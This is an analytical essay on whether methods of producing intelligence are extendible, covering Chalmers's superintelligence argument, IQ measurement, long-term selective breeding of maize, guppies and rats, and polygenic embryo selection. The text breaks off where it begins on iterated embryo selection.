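# Whether intelligence is extendible: breeding, brain emulation and designed AI as routes beyond the human level

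## What it means for a method of producing intelligence to be extendible

In debates about superintelligence, a method of producing intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers used the term in *The Singularity* (2010) to distinguish making a mind from making a better one. People have always been able to make human-level minds by having children, but Chalmers pointed out that this method is not extendible, because having better sex would not necessarily make their babies geniuses.

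The distinction bears on the old expectation that soon after somebody builds an artificial mind as good as a human one, a better one will follow. Whether that is true may depend on how the first one is built.

### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers worked with three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, which is much narrower than the everyday sense of the word (a chess program does not qualify). AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument for superintelligence then has three premises:

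1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for anything that keeps people or machines from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. A method that nobody knows how to improve would make the extension premise false rather than count as a defeater.

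The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and declined to guess what principles its successors would use. Because the argument starts from a machine already well above the human level, it supports amplification but does not explain how to get above the human level in the first place, which is the step the extension premise covers.

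### The argument for extension

Chalmers first offered an informal reason. Computer products go out of date soon after they appear because somebody makes a better one, and AI should be no exception. The stricter version runs like this:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produced an AI will yield an AI+.
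4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI there will soon be AI+.

The argument depends on its first step, because Chalmers says the second and third follow directly from the definition of "extendible". If the word means that people can easily improve the method and get more intelligent systems from it, then people can improve it and the resulting systems will be more intelligent.

The third step has a small gap, though. AI begins at the level of the average human and AI+ begins above the best one, so an improvement from average to slightly above average would satisfy the definition but fall well short of AI+. The definition therefore has to require an improvement large enough to cross that range, but no larger. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers wrote that "small finite extendibility is enough" for the step from AI to AI+. A method has small finite extendibility if people can push it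 somewhat past the human level, and indefinite extendibility if they can push it without limit. The extension premise would still be true if a method had only the first.

### Which methods qualify

Chalmers considers reproduction "not obviously extendible", though he adds, "Perhaps biological reproduction will be extendible using future technologies such as genetic engineering". He says the same of brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate behavior, because past a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulation might still help if engineers ran the copies faster, ran many of them together or edited them, but Chalmers regarded those methods as supplements to emulation.

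His wording on emulation varies slightly. He began one paragraph by saying that "brain emulation on its own is not clearly a path to AI+" and ended it by saying that emulation will not suffice on its own. According to The New Atlantis, he was blunter in an earlier talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where he said that the intelligence explosion needs an extendible method and that neither reproduction nor emulation is one. The cautious version is the better one to test because it leaves room for evidence.

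Chalmers thought three other methods were likely to be extendible. A directly programmed AI could probably be improved in several respects, as almost every program can, though he doubted that direct programming would be the method that succeeds. If machine learning produces the first AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. He thought the same was true of artificial evolution, in which programmers breed a population of programs by variation and selection.

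These arguments are brief for such large claims. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) disputed the one about machine learning, questioning why it should be likely that anyone can soon improve the algorithm. Walsh wrote that progress in learning algorithms had not been especially fast or easy, and that algorithms often reach a limit on a task, after which no amount of tuning helps. Walsh added that deep learning had so far been improved through human effort rather than by the systems themselves.

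The last point does not count against the extension premise, which requires only that somebody, not necessarily the machine, can improve the method. The first point was fair in 2016 but looks weaker now. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly threefold a year over the past decade and cites a more recent estimate of sixfold. Most of the gain came from many small changes. These figures measure the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They do not by themselves show that a higher level was achievable, although developers can use the saved computation to try for one.

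As a fallback, Chalmers argued that if the first AI comes from a method that is not extendible, that method may soon lead to one that is. Emulated brains could work as researchers, and experiments on them could teach people how cognition works. He also thought that if AI is possible at all, it should be possible to produce it by learning or evolution. Ordinary reproduction is a precedent of sorts, since it produced the people who now build learning machines, though it took a long time. The precedent also shows that the fallback is incomplete, because somebody still has to show that the second method is extendible.

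People might also enhance human brains without AI, by genetic, pharmacological, surgical or educational means. Chalmers defined the human level by current standards, so that enhanced people could exceed it. But he suspected that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

### Whether the human level could be a ceiling

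Chalmers allowed that the claim about extendible methods could fail in two ways. Humans may be at a limit point in the space of possible minds, either because nothing more intelligent is possible or because they are at a local maximum, with no easy path to anything higher. Or human designers may be able to reach the human level but go no further, even though better minds are possible. He found neither idea very plausible in advance.

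Chalmers makes a good case against an absolute limit. Physics and the theory of computation must impose some bound, but there is little reason to think that human cognition is near it, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached it just recently. The possibility that human intelligence is at a local maximum is harder to dismiss, because selection by small steps can easily leave a species on one. Chalmers answered that intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, so there should be many ways up, and that designers are not confined to small steps. They can notice a promising region some distance away and go straight there, which he called "hill-leaping". That answer works better for programs than for animals, because a breeder has to start from existing animals.

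Chalmers answered the objection that human designers face a limit by saying that people can evidently program, and that they probably have the capacity to emulate physical systems such as brains and to improve on them. Walsh complained that arguments of this sort assume what is in dispute, that humans are clever enough to start the process. The complaint has some merit, because Chalmers's reply relies on his own earlier case for AI and AI+. Better evidence comes from existing systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the two Genewein and colleagues mention, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. So no general law stops designers from building something better than themselves at a task, though these examples don't show whether they can do so in every domain.

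Walsh saw no reason to suppose that human intelligence is either close to the limit or far from it. Genewein and colleagues are closer to Chalmers and think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence. They qualify this claim as applying "at least" to collectives of AI systems, which makes it much easier to defend.

### What "more intelligent" is measured by

All of this assumes that we can compare the intelligence of two systems. The familiar measure for people is IQ. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2 percent score above 130.

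An IQ score is essentially a rank. In *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples*, a simulation study of how tests get their norms, the researchers ranked raw scores among people of the same age and converted the ranks to points on a bell curve. This is why IQ scores are, as *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues, at best ordinal. They put people in order, but the difference in ability between 100 and 115 need not equal the difference between 130 and 145, so it makes no sense on this scale to call someone 10 percent more intelligent.

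IQ also stops working as a measure at the top of the human range, which is where the extension premise begins. If one extends the bell curve to a population of eight billion, the top person is a little over six standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195, a score no test could confirm. An AI+ would outrank that person by definition, but a rank cannot show by how much. Chalmers himself stretched the scale in replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise in raw test scores of about three IQ points a decade, as a source of growing intelligence that needs no machines. Chalmers answered that this gives 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but far short of AI++. Ninety points is six standard deviations, about the distance from the average person to the top of the curve. The figure is useful as a rough indication of how far extension has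 to reach, but it has no meaning as a measurement.

To compare intelligence across different kinds of system, Chalmers stipulated that only behavior counts, including both what a system outputs and what it would output in other circumstances. This sets aside whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything. Genewein and colleagues take as their ideal the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They use it for orientation, not as a working test. In practice, researchers compare AI models using batteries of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the quality of those benchmarks limits the quality of the comparison.

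Among people, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer says this factor usually explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer applied the same analysis to language models and found that one factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer points out that such high figures partly reflect release dates, because early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training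 models specifically to reason. The second group has only four models, so the drop is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if methods can extend some abilities faster than others.

Chalmers had prepared for readers who reject a single measure. His argument needs only some specific cognitive capacity that one can compare between systems. Call it G, and suppose that it is programming ability. Write G(x) for the level of system x, and G′(x) for the highest level that x is able to give to a system it creates. The extension premise for this capacity then comes down to an inequality:

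G′(humans) > G(humans)

In words, people can build something that programs better than they do. Amplification also requires G′ to keep pace with G from one generation to the next, which is the proportionality thesis. People may care less about programming than about some other capacity H, such as scientific reasoning, so Chalmers added a link between G and H. G "loosely tracks" H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system of the relevant kind exceeds that level of H. He called the extent of such correlations a substantive open question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be too human-centered to trust. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

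A further stipulation is that a system does not become more intelligent if it runs faster and nothing else about it changes. Walsh, adapting an idea from the novelist Vernor Vinge, made the same point with a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), however, that unlimited growth in computing power is a speed explosion by definition, but whether anyone perceives an intelligence explosion depends on what has sped up. Chalmers granted in his reply that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, since a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us. He settled for separating faster hardware from better algorithms and left the meaning of "intelligence" to stipulation.

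How we define an extension of intelligence affects how we read current forecasts. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They argue that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would plausibly meet that bar even if no single system exceeded human level. Under Chalmers's rule, the speed would not count, so the individual systems would not be AI+.

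### Four questions for each case

Whether a method is extendible is partly an empirical matter, and several methods have a record to examine. Four questions apply to each. The first is what people can increase, such as the number of offspring they choose among, the number of neurons or the amount of computation. The second is how much an increase improves a measured capacity. The third is where the gains stop, and whether that point is below the human level, a little above it, or not yet in sight. The fourth is how much of the gain came from scale (more of the same ingredients in a given design) and how much from architecture (a change in how the brain or program is organized). In his sentence on machine learning, Chalmers mentioned both a better algorithm and a longer learning process, which allows for gains from design and from quantity, but he did not say which would matter more.

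## Selective breeding in maize, guppies and rats

Reproduction alone leaves a population's average roughly unchanged. Breeders also measure the young and let only the best reproduce. This method differs from the one Chalmers thought not obviously extendible, and people have used it successfully for thousands of years. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) doubts that any wild hen ever laid at the modern rate.

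### How selection moves a population

Breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation. R is the response, or how far the average of their offspring is above that same average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring. It equals the share of a trait's variation that is additive genetic variance, meaning variation from gene variants whose effects add up. The rest of the parents' advantage came from good soil, luck or particular combinations of genes, and most of it disappears in the next generation.

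Suppose some plants average 100 on a trait, with a standard deviation (SD) of 10. If a breeder keeps the best fifth, these parents will average about 114, so S is 14. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation will average 107. If the breeder repeats this every generation, and the heritability and SD stay the same, the average will reach 135 after five generations and 170 after ten. That is seven SDs above the original average, a level only about one plant in 800 billion would have reached in the original population. The breeder can get a field of such plants in ten generations while growing only a modest number at a time.

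This works because sexual reproduction reshuffles gene variants. If capital letters stand for variants that raise a trait, an AAbb parent and an aaBB parent each have two of the four possible raising variants, and so do all their AaBb offspring. But when those offspring mate with one another, on average one grandchild in sixteen will be AABB, with more raising variants than any of its parents or grandparents.

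With many genes there is far more room. Suppose that 400 gene copies affect a trait equally and that each has a one in five chance of being the raising version. The average individual then has 80 raising copies and the SD is 8, so almost everyone has between 56 and 104. An individual with all 400 would be 40 SDs above the average. Nobody could find one by searching the original population, but selection makes the raising versions more common in each generation, until combinations that were once absurdly improbable become ordinary. (Hsu applies the same kind of arithmetic to human intelligence.)

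Progress should stop when every individual has all the gene versions that raise the trait, because breeders then have no genetic differences left to choose between. That can take a long time if very many genes are involved. Barton explains in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* that when selection on each gene is weak enough compared with random changes, selection has a negligible effect on the genetic variance, even if the genes interact.

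### A century of maize

The best long test of these ideas began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins started breeding a single variety of maize, Burr's White, at the University of Illinois. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews more than a century of results. Hopkins bred four lines, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. The breeders analyzed individual ears and kept about one in five, most recently 12 out of 60. After 48 generations, their successors started reverse lines, which they bred in the opposite direction to find out whether the variation had run out.

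By 2005 the high-oil line had been through 106 generations of selection and the high-protein line through 105.

| Line | Start | Late in the experiment | Limit reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% oil | 22.4% (generation 100) | No |
| Low oil | 4.7% oil | Almost 0% | Yes, no progress after generation 76 |
| High protein | 10.9% protein | 26.9% (generation 99) | No |
| Low protein | 10.9% protein | 4.4% (generation 70) | Yes, no progress after generation 76 |

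The low-oil line would have had to stop near zero however much genetic variation it had left, because oil content cannot fall below zero. It still had some variation, since researchers found significant genetic variance in all four lines at generation 65, and the breeders who had reversed direction in the low-oil line were still raising its oil content at generation 100. The low-protein line stopped well above zero, perhaps because a kernel needs some protein to develop. The two low lines therefore don't prove that selection stops working after 76 generations. The high lines must have a ceiling too, since a kernel cannot be more than 100 percent oil, but they were far from it.

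Dudley's figures also show how the floor at zero oil stopped progress in the low line. Realized heritability, which breeders calculate afterwards by dividing the response by the selection differential, fell in both oil lines from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The high line's gain per generation fell only from 2.2 to about 1.6 grams of oil per kilogram, while the low line's progress fell from 2.1 grams to almost nothing. If heritability was the same in both lines, the difference must come from the selection differential. As the high line's average rose, its ears varied more in oil content, so the best fifth were further above the rest. In the low line, the ears were all close to zero, which left breeders little variation to select from.

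The population geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, put the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines at about 32 times the original SD. That figure is probably too low now. Dudley reports a difference of 34 original SDs at generation 61, when the lines were 14 percentage points apart. By generation 100 they were about 22 points apart, or more than 50 original SDs.

These numbers make the change in the maize sound larger than it was. The original ears varied very little in oil content, with an SD of about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise of some 43 SDs in the high line meant a little less than five times as much oil. We can make that conversion because oil percentages measure a real quantity. IQ is only a rank, so we can't check a gain in IQ the same way.

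The high lines seem to have kept improving for so long mostly because many genes affect each trait and the helpful variants were uncommon at first. Dudley gives estimates of 69 effective genetic factors for oil and 173 for protein, and puts the favorable variants at only about 20 and 24 percent of the copies in Burr's White. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil and that none accounted for more than 2 percent of it. Dudley thinks interactions between genes also helped. A variant that does nothing in one genetic background may matter in another, so selection can expose new variation as it changes the background. New mutations may also have played a part.

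### Forecasting from a trend line

This progress looks steady in hindsight, but breeders could not forecast it well. In *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, Leng (1961) compared predictions with actual results over the first 61 generations. Extrapolated trend lines were seriously wrong in at least 9 of 12 cases, and a selection-response formula was not much more accurate.

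Leng had more success by asking which part of the kernel was changing. The oil content of a kernel depends on the size of the germ (the embryo, where most of the oil is) and on how oily it is. Selection for high oil had mainly made the germ bigger, while selection for low oil had mainly made it less oily. A prediction based on these two components was very accurate for the high-oil line and reasonably good for the low-oil one. Leng's data did not allow the same analysis for protein.

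A trend line can fail when somebody changes the conditions. At generation 53 the breeders began adding nitrogen fertilizer, and the high-protein line's gain per generation rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram. The fertilizer presumably let plants with variants for high protein produce more protein, so breeders could pick them out. A forecaster with data from only the first 52 generations could not have predicted the increase.

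Leng's comparison is a reason to be less confident in a forecast based only on a curve when the forecaster doesn't know what is producing it. The evidence doesn't favor pessimists over optimists. The low lines stopped progressing, but Dudley concludes that total progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted from the variation in an ordinary starting population.

Starch content fell as oil and protein content rose in the lines bred for them. In the high-oil line, starch fell from 43.5 to 33.6 percent between generations 65 and 100, while oil rose from 16.1 to 22.4 percent. Part of the decline is arithmetic, since a larger share of oil or protein leaves a smaller share for everything else, but it is still a drawback for anyone who wants the starch.

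### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for a trait closer to intelligence than oil content. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, they bred these small tropical fish for brain weight relative to body size.

*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes a breeding experiment with three replicates of 75 pairs each. Because a living guppy's brain can't be weighed, the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains before choosing which offspring to breed. They first bred the offspring of the top and bottom quarters for brain size, and in later generations those of the 30 pairs with the largest brains and the 30 with the smallest.

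The guppies' brains changed quickly. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports that relative brain size differed by 13.6 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines by the fourth generation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) reports a 15.4 percent difference by the fifth, along with an 11.9 percent difference in the number of neurons. These figures compare two lines that the team bred in opposite directions, so the large-brained fish had a smaller gain over ordinary guppies.

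The evidence supports the view that larger brains improved the guppies' performance on some tasks, but it leaves a general improvement in doubt. Large-brained females were better at telling different numbers of symbols apart. In Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), *A larger brain confers a benefit*, large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that the females' result showed better learning, and the team defended its interpretation in Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The 2020 experiment found no similar advantage when it tested 96 females on serial reversal learning, in which the rewarded option keeps switching. Brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used.

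The drawbacks were clearer. Large-brained guppies had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. The group later found that large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks and did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently. These findings fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the idea that brain tissue uses so much energy that an animal with more of it must use less elsewhere.

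Leslie Aiello, one of the anthropologists who proposed that hypothesis, was nevertheless wary of extending the result beyond guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she asked for similar work on other species, particularly mammals such as mice.

Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, studied mice from lines bred for high or low basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest. The high-metabolism mice had better cognitive abilities, but their hippocampus, a region important for memory, was no larger. It had more densely packed neurons and more of an enzyme that indicates how much energy neurons use. Denser packing in the same volume means more neurons, so the gain may still come from scale, though weighing the brain would not reveal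 it.

A second follow-up, *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (2025), suggests that the drawbacks of a larger brain depend on which part grows. It tested guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Shoals of these fish reached a decision faster when faced with a model predator, and earlier work had found that the fish also did better in several standard cognitive tests. Researchers have reported no reduction in gut size or number of offspring in these lines. If that holds up, enlarging one useful region is a better trade-off than enlarging the whole brain, though it may harm the animal in ways that nobody has measured.

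### Tryon's rats

Breeders can also select directly for behavior. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes one such experiment, which the psychologist Robert Tryon began in 1927. Tryon ran each of 142 rats 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often it entered one. He then mated the best rats from the best litters with one another, and did the same with the worst rats from the worst litters. A machine delivered the rats to the maze and an electric device recorded their errors, so that handling would not influence the results.

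By about the seventh generation, there was almost no overlap between the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" strains. Further selection had almost no effect, although Tryon kept it up for 18 generations. He may have used up most of the useful variation in a small founding population. The maze could also have limited progress in the bright strain, because a rat cannot make fewer than zero errors, just as maize cannot contain less than zero oil. However, this limit would not explain why the dull strain also stopped changing.

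The difference between the strains was real. *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) reported on a similar breeding experiment that had reached its 16th generation, and according to Hall its early results resembled Tryon's. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview of the research, rejects the suggestion that Tryon's results came from experimenters' expectations. Some readers have drawn that conclusion from a 1963 experiment in which students got slightly different results from ordinary rats that they believed were bright or dull, but the overview says that this effect was far too small and that no human handled Tryon's rats during the tests.

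It is much less clear that the bright rats were more intelligent. In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle published a broad comparison of the two strains, *The Organization of Hereditary Maze-Brightness and Maze-Dullness*. He found that the bright rats' advantage was largely specific to the kind of maze Tryon had used, and that the dull rats did as well or better on some other learning tasks. Searle traced much of the difference to motivation and temperament, such as how strongly food attracted the rats and how fearful they were.

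Tryon had bred rats that were good at one maze, and the rats he called dull were better at a task that relied on visual cues. Hall describes an experiment in which rats faced a puzzle with no solution. Bright rats tended to try spatial rules, such as always turning the same way, while dull rats tended to try visual ones. One would then expect the dull rats to do well where visual cues matter. In 1969, experimenters tested small groups from both strains on a task in which the rats had to tell light from dark compartments and then adjust when the rule reversed. The dull strain did better, and when the reward was food, the two strains' scores did not overlap on any measure.

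A further reason for doubt is that a rat may not need a mental map to solve Tryon's maze. In a recent review, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) suggest that it could memorize a series of left and right turns, or perhaps follow the scent of earlier rats. When Edward Tolman and colleagues gave Tryon's rats a chance to take a new shortcut to food in 1946, about as many dull rats as bright ones took it. The shortcut result is weak evidence, because most attempts to repeat the experiment have failed and it may not be a good test of mental maps.

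### What a breeder can count on

Selection on a heritable trait usually works and can carry a population well past the best individual it started with, so in that sense reproduction with selection is an extendible method. But the breeder's equation applies to whatever the breeder measures. If a rat's maze score depends partly on appetite or a preference for left turns, selection will increase those too.

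A breeder could reduce this problem by scoring animals on many different tasks and selecting on the total. Selecting people on one mental test would probably raise scores on others somewhat, because of the common factor *g*. But *g* describes people as they are now, and nobody knows whether it would persist through many generations of strong selection.

The drawbacks are harder to avoid, because a breeder finds them only by looking for them. They also matter less to a protected animal. A guppy with a small gut can manage in a tank where somebody feeds it six days a week. People who wanted more intelligent descendants might gladly accept a similar trade-off, but they would be less happy to discover a drawback that nobody had thought to measure.

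Time is the most serious difficulty for Chalmers's argument. Maize produces a generation every year and people produce one about every 25 years, so ten generations of human selection would take 250 years, and a hundred would take 2,500. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades. A breeding program would also require control over who has children, which almost everyone would rightly refuse. Selection would have to produce much more of its gain in a single generation to be useful within decades.

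## Selecting human embryos for intelligence

In vitro fertilization (IVF) allows selection within a single generation, because it often gives a couple several embryos to choose from. If a DNA test could predict which embryo would become the most intelligent adult, the parents could implant that one, and nobody would have to control who has children with whom.

Companies already sell tests that screen embryos for intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, which screens embryos for health risks and for traits such as height, longevity and IQ. An article from UC Davis cites a 2025 newspaper report that some parents pay up to $50,000 for genetic services that include a promise to screen for IQ.

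### Polygenic scores

Embryo tests for intelligence use polygenic scores, which predict a trait from many gene variants at once. Researchers collect DNA and intelligence test results from several hundred thousand people and estimate, for each variant, how much higher or lower its carriers score on average. Each variant makes very little difference, so the estimates are useful only when added together. To score an embryo, a laboratory removes a few cells, reads their DNA and adds up the estimates for the variants it finds.

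The estimates are correlations, so a variant can count toward the score without affecting the brain. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people also tend to live in the same regions and in similar social and economic circumstances. Genes can also correlate with upbringing. Parents who carry a variant that makes them keen readers may fill the house with books, and their children will tend to inherit the variant and grow up with the books.

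Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, and each child randomly inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, the most likely reason is their DNA. Embryos from one couple are also siblings, so this comparison is the relevant one for choosing among them.

### How well the best-documented score works

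In April 2026, Herasight's researchers published a test of the company's polygenic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British research database. They had excluded these siblings from the data they used to build the score. Across the whole sample, people whose score was one SD higher did 0.406 SDs better on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Between siblings, the figure was 0.355, about an eighth lower.

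The reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their two results correlate at about 0.61, so a good part of any single result is luck. Luck weakens every correlation with the test, and the usual correction is to divide by the square root of the reliability:

0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

A second sample, 736 pairs of American twins and siblings aged nine and ten, gave 0.408 after a similar correction. The two samples together gave about 0.45.

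Parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on a short quiz, so the corrected figure is the right one to use. But it measures how well the score predicts the stable part of performance on this particular test, which may include a knack for number puzzles as well as general intelligence. The researchers partly addressed this by estimating a common factor from eight measures in UK Biobank, which gave a coefficient of 0.44.

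A bigger problem is that nobody outside the company can check the score. The researchers all work for Herasight and own shares in it, and Herasight paid for the work. Because the company sells the score, they described only in outline how they built it. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. The editors accepted it anyway but added a note that, without the algorithm, nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. The researchers also repeated their analysis with a score that others can reproduce, and reported that their main conclusions held. That supports their claim that the score keeps most of its predictive power within families, but it can't confirm the 0.45.

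A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, reports a very similar result. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's newest score explains about 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings, after an adjustment for test error, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Nucleus also sells its score and tested it on UK Biobank siblings too, so its result is only a weak independent check.

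The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more skeptical. Gusev's essay about earlier scores, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (The Infinitesimal), put a ceiling of about 14 percent on the within-family variance in IQ that any score of this type could explain. That is the share a large study of siblings had attributed to common variants, and the best score Gusev considered explained 4.9 percent. Herasight's uncorrected coefficient implies 12.6 percent, just under the ceiling. Its corrected coefficient implies about 21 percent, but most of the apparent conflict comes from the correction for test error, which Gusev did not make.

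Gusev also describes an unexplained result. In one analysis of UK Biobank, variants associated with higher cognitive scores in the people who carried them tended to be associated with lower scores in carriers' children who had not inherited them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Gusev doesn't think the genes really work in opposite directions, and suspects confounding that researchers don't yet understand. The sibling comparison should exclude most of this confounding, but the result is a reason to be careful about predicting effects over several generations.

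### What choosing the best embryo is worth

The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with one picked at random, is the product of four numbers:

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 0.71 × b × 15

E(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve will be, on average. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

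The 0.71 is there because siblings differ less than unrelated people. If parents pair up at random with respect to the trait, half of the additive genetic variance in a population is between siblings of the same family. The SD is the square root of the variance, so the additive genetic SD among siblings is about 0.71 times the population's. If people tend to marry others with similar scores, the number is a little lower.

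The coefficient b, measured between siblings, is about 0.45, and multiplying by 15 converts the result into IQ points. For ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7.4 points. The table also shows the gain from a perfect score, one that captures all the additive variance. Assuming additive variance is half of the total variance in IQ, the coefficient for a perfect score would be 0.71.

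| Embryos | E(n) | Gain with b = 0.45 | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.5 | 24.3 |

The first few embryos bring most of the gain. Going from ten to twenty adds only 1.6 points, and doubling the gain from ten takes about a thousand embryos. Gwern gives two reasons in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Each additional embryo is less likely to be the best so far: the chance is one in eleven for the eleventh and one in 101 for the hundred-and-first. A new best also tends to beat the old one by less, because very high scores are rare on a bell curve. A more accurate score helps in every row of the table, but even a perfect one would increase the current gain by only a little over half.

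All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Some embryos don't survive freezing, some fail to implant and some pregnancies end in miscarriage, so parents often get their second or third choice. Patients also typically have closer to five embryos than ten. Gwern modeled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using a 2016 score with which selecting from ten embryos would have gained about 3 points, and found realistic gains of only 0.4 and 0.7 points. The coefficient is now roughly two and a half times as high, which would raise these gains to between one and two points.

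Advertising can make the gain look larger. Nucleus promoted its score with a figure of 14 IQ points, which is the predicted gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Parents without the score would not deliberately choose the lowest embryo, so an average embryo is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the gain is half as large, about 7 points, which agrees with the formula.

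An average gain of 7 points is also compatible with very poor predictions about individual embryos. Hsu reports that the IQs of siblings who grow up together correlate at 0.47, so siblings' IQs vary around their family's average with an SD of about 11 points. The SD of their predicted IQs is less than 5 points. Of two siblings chosen at random, the one with the higher predicted IQ will have the higher actual IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Freedom Bunker reports that the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening at all.

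Gusev adds that the gain from selecting among ten embryos, which the essay put at no more than 6 points, is smaller than the 8 points by which one person's scores typically differ when they take a test twice in a month. This matters to a couple hoping to notice a difference in their own child, but less to the question of whether selection can raise intelligence, because averaging over many children cancels out the random variation in scores and leaves the gain.

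A single round of selection therefore produces a real but small gain. Seven IQ points is about half a standard deviation, while the most intelligent human alive is more than six standard deviations above the mean.

### Selecting repeatedly in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, judged that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years. They thought it could produce very large changes if combined with making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

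With eggs from stem cells, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. That alone would not get them far, as the bottom rows of the table show. The much larger gains would come from iterated embryo selection, which compresses many generations of breeding into laboratory work:

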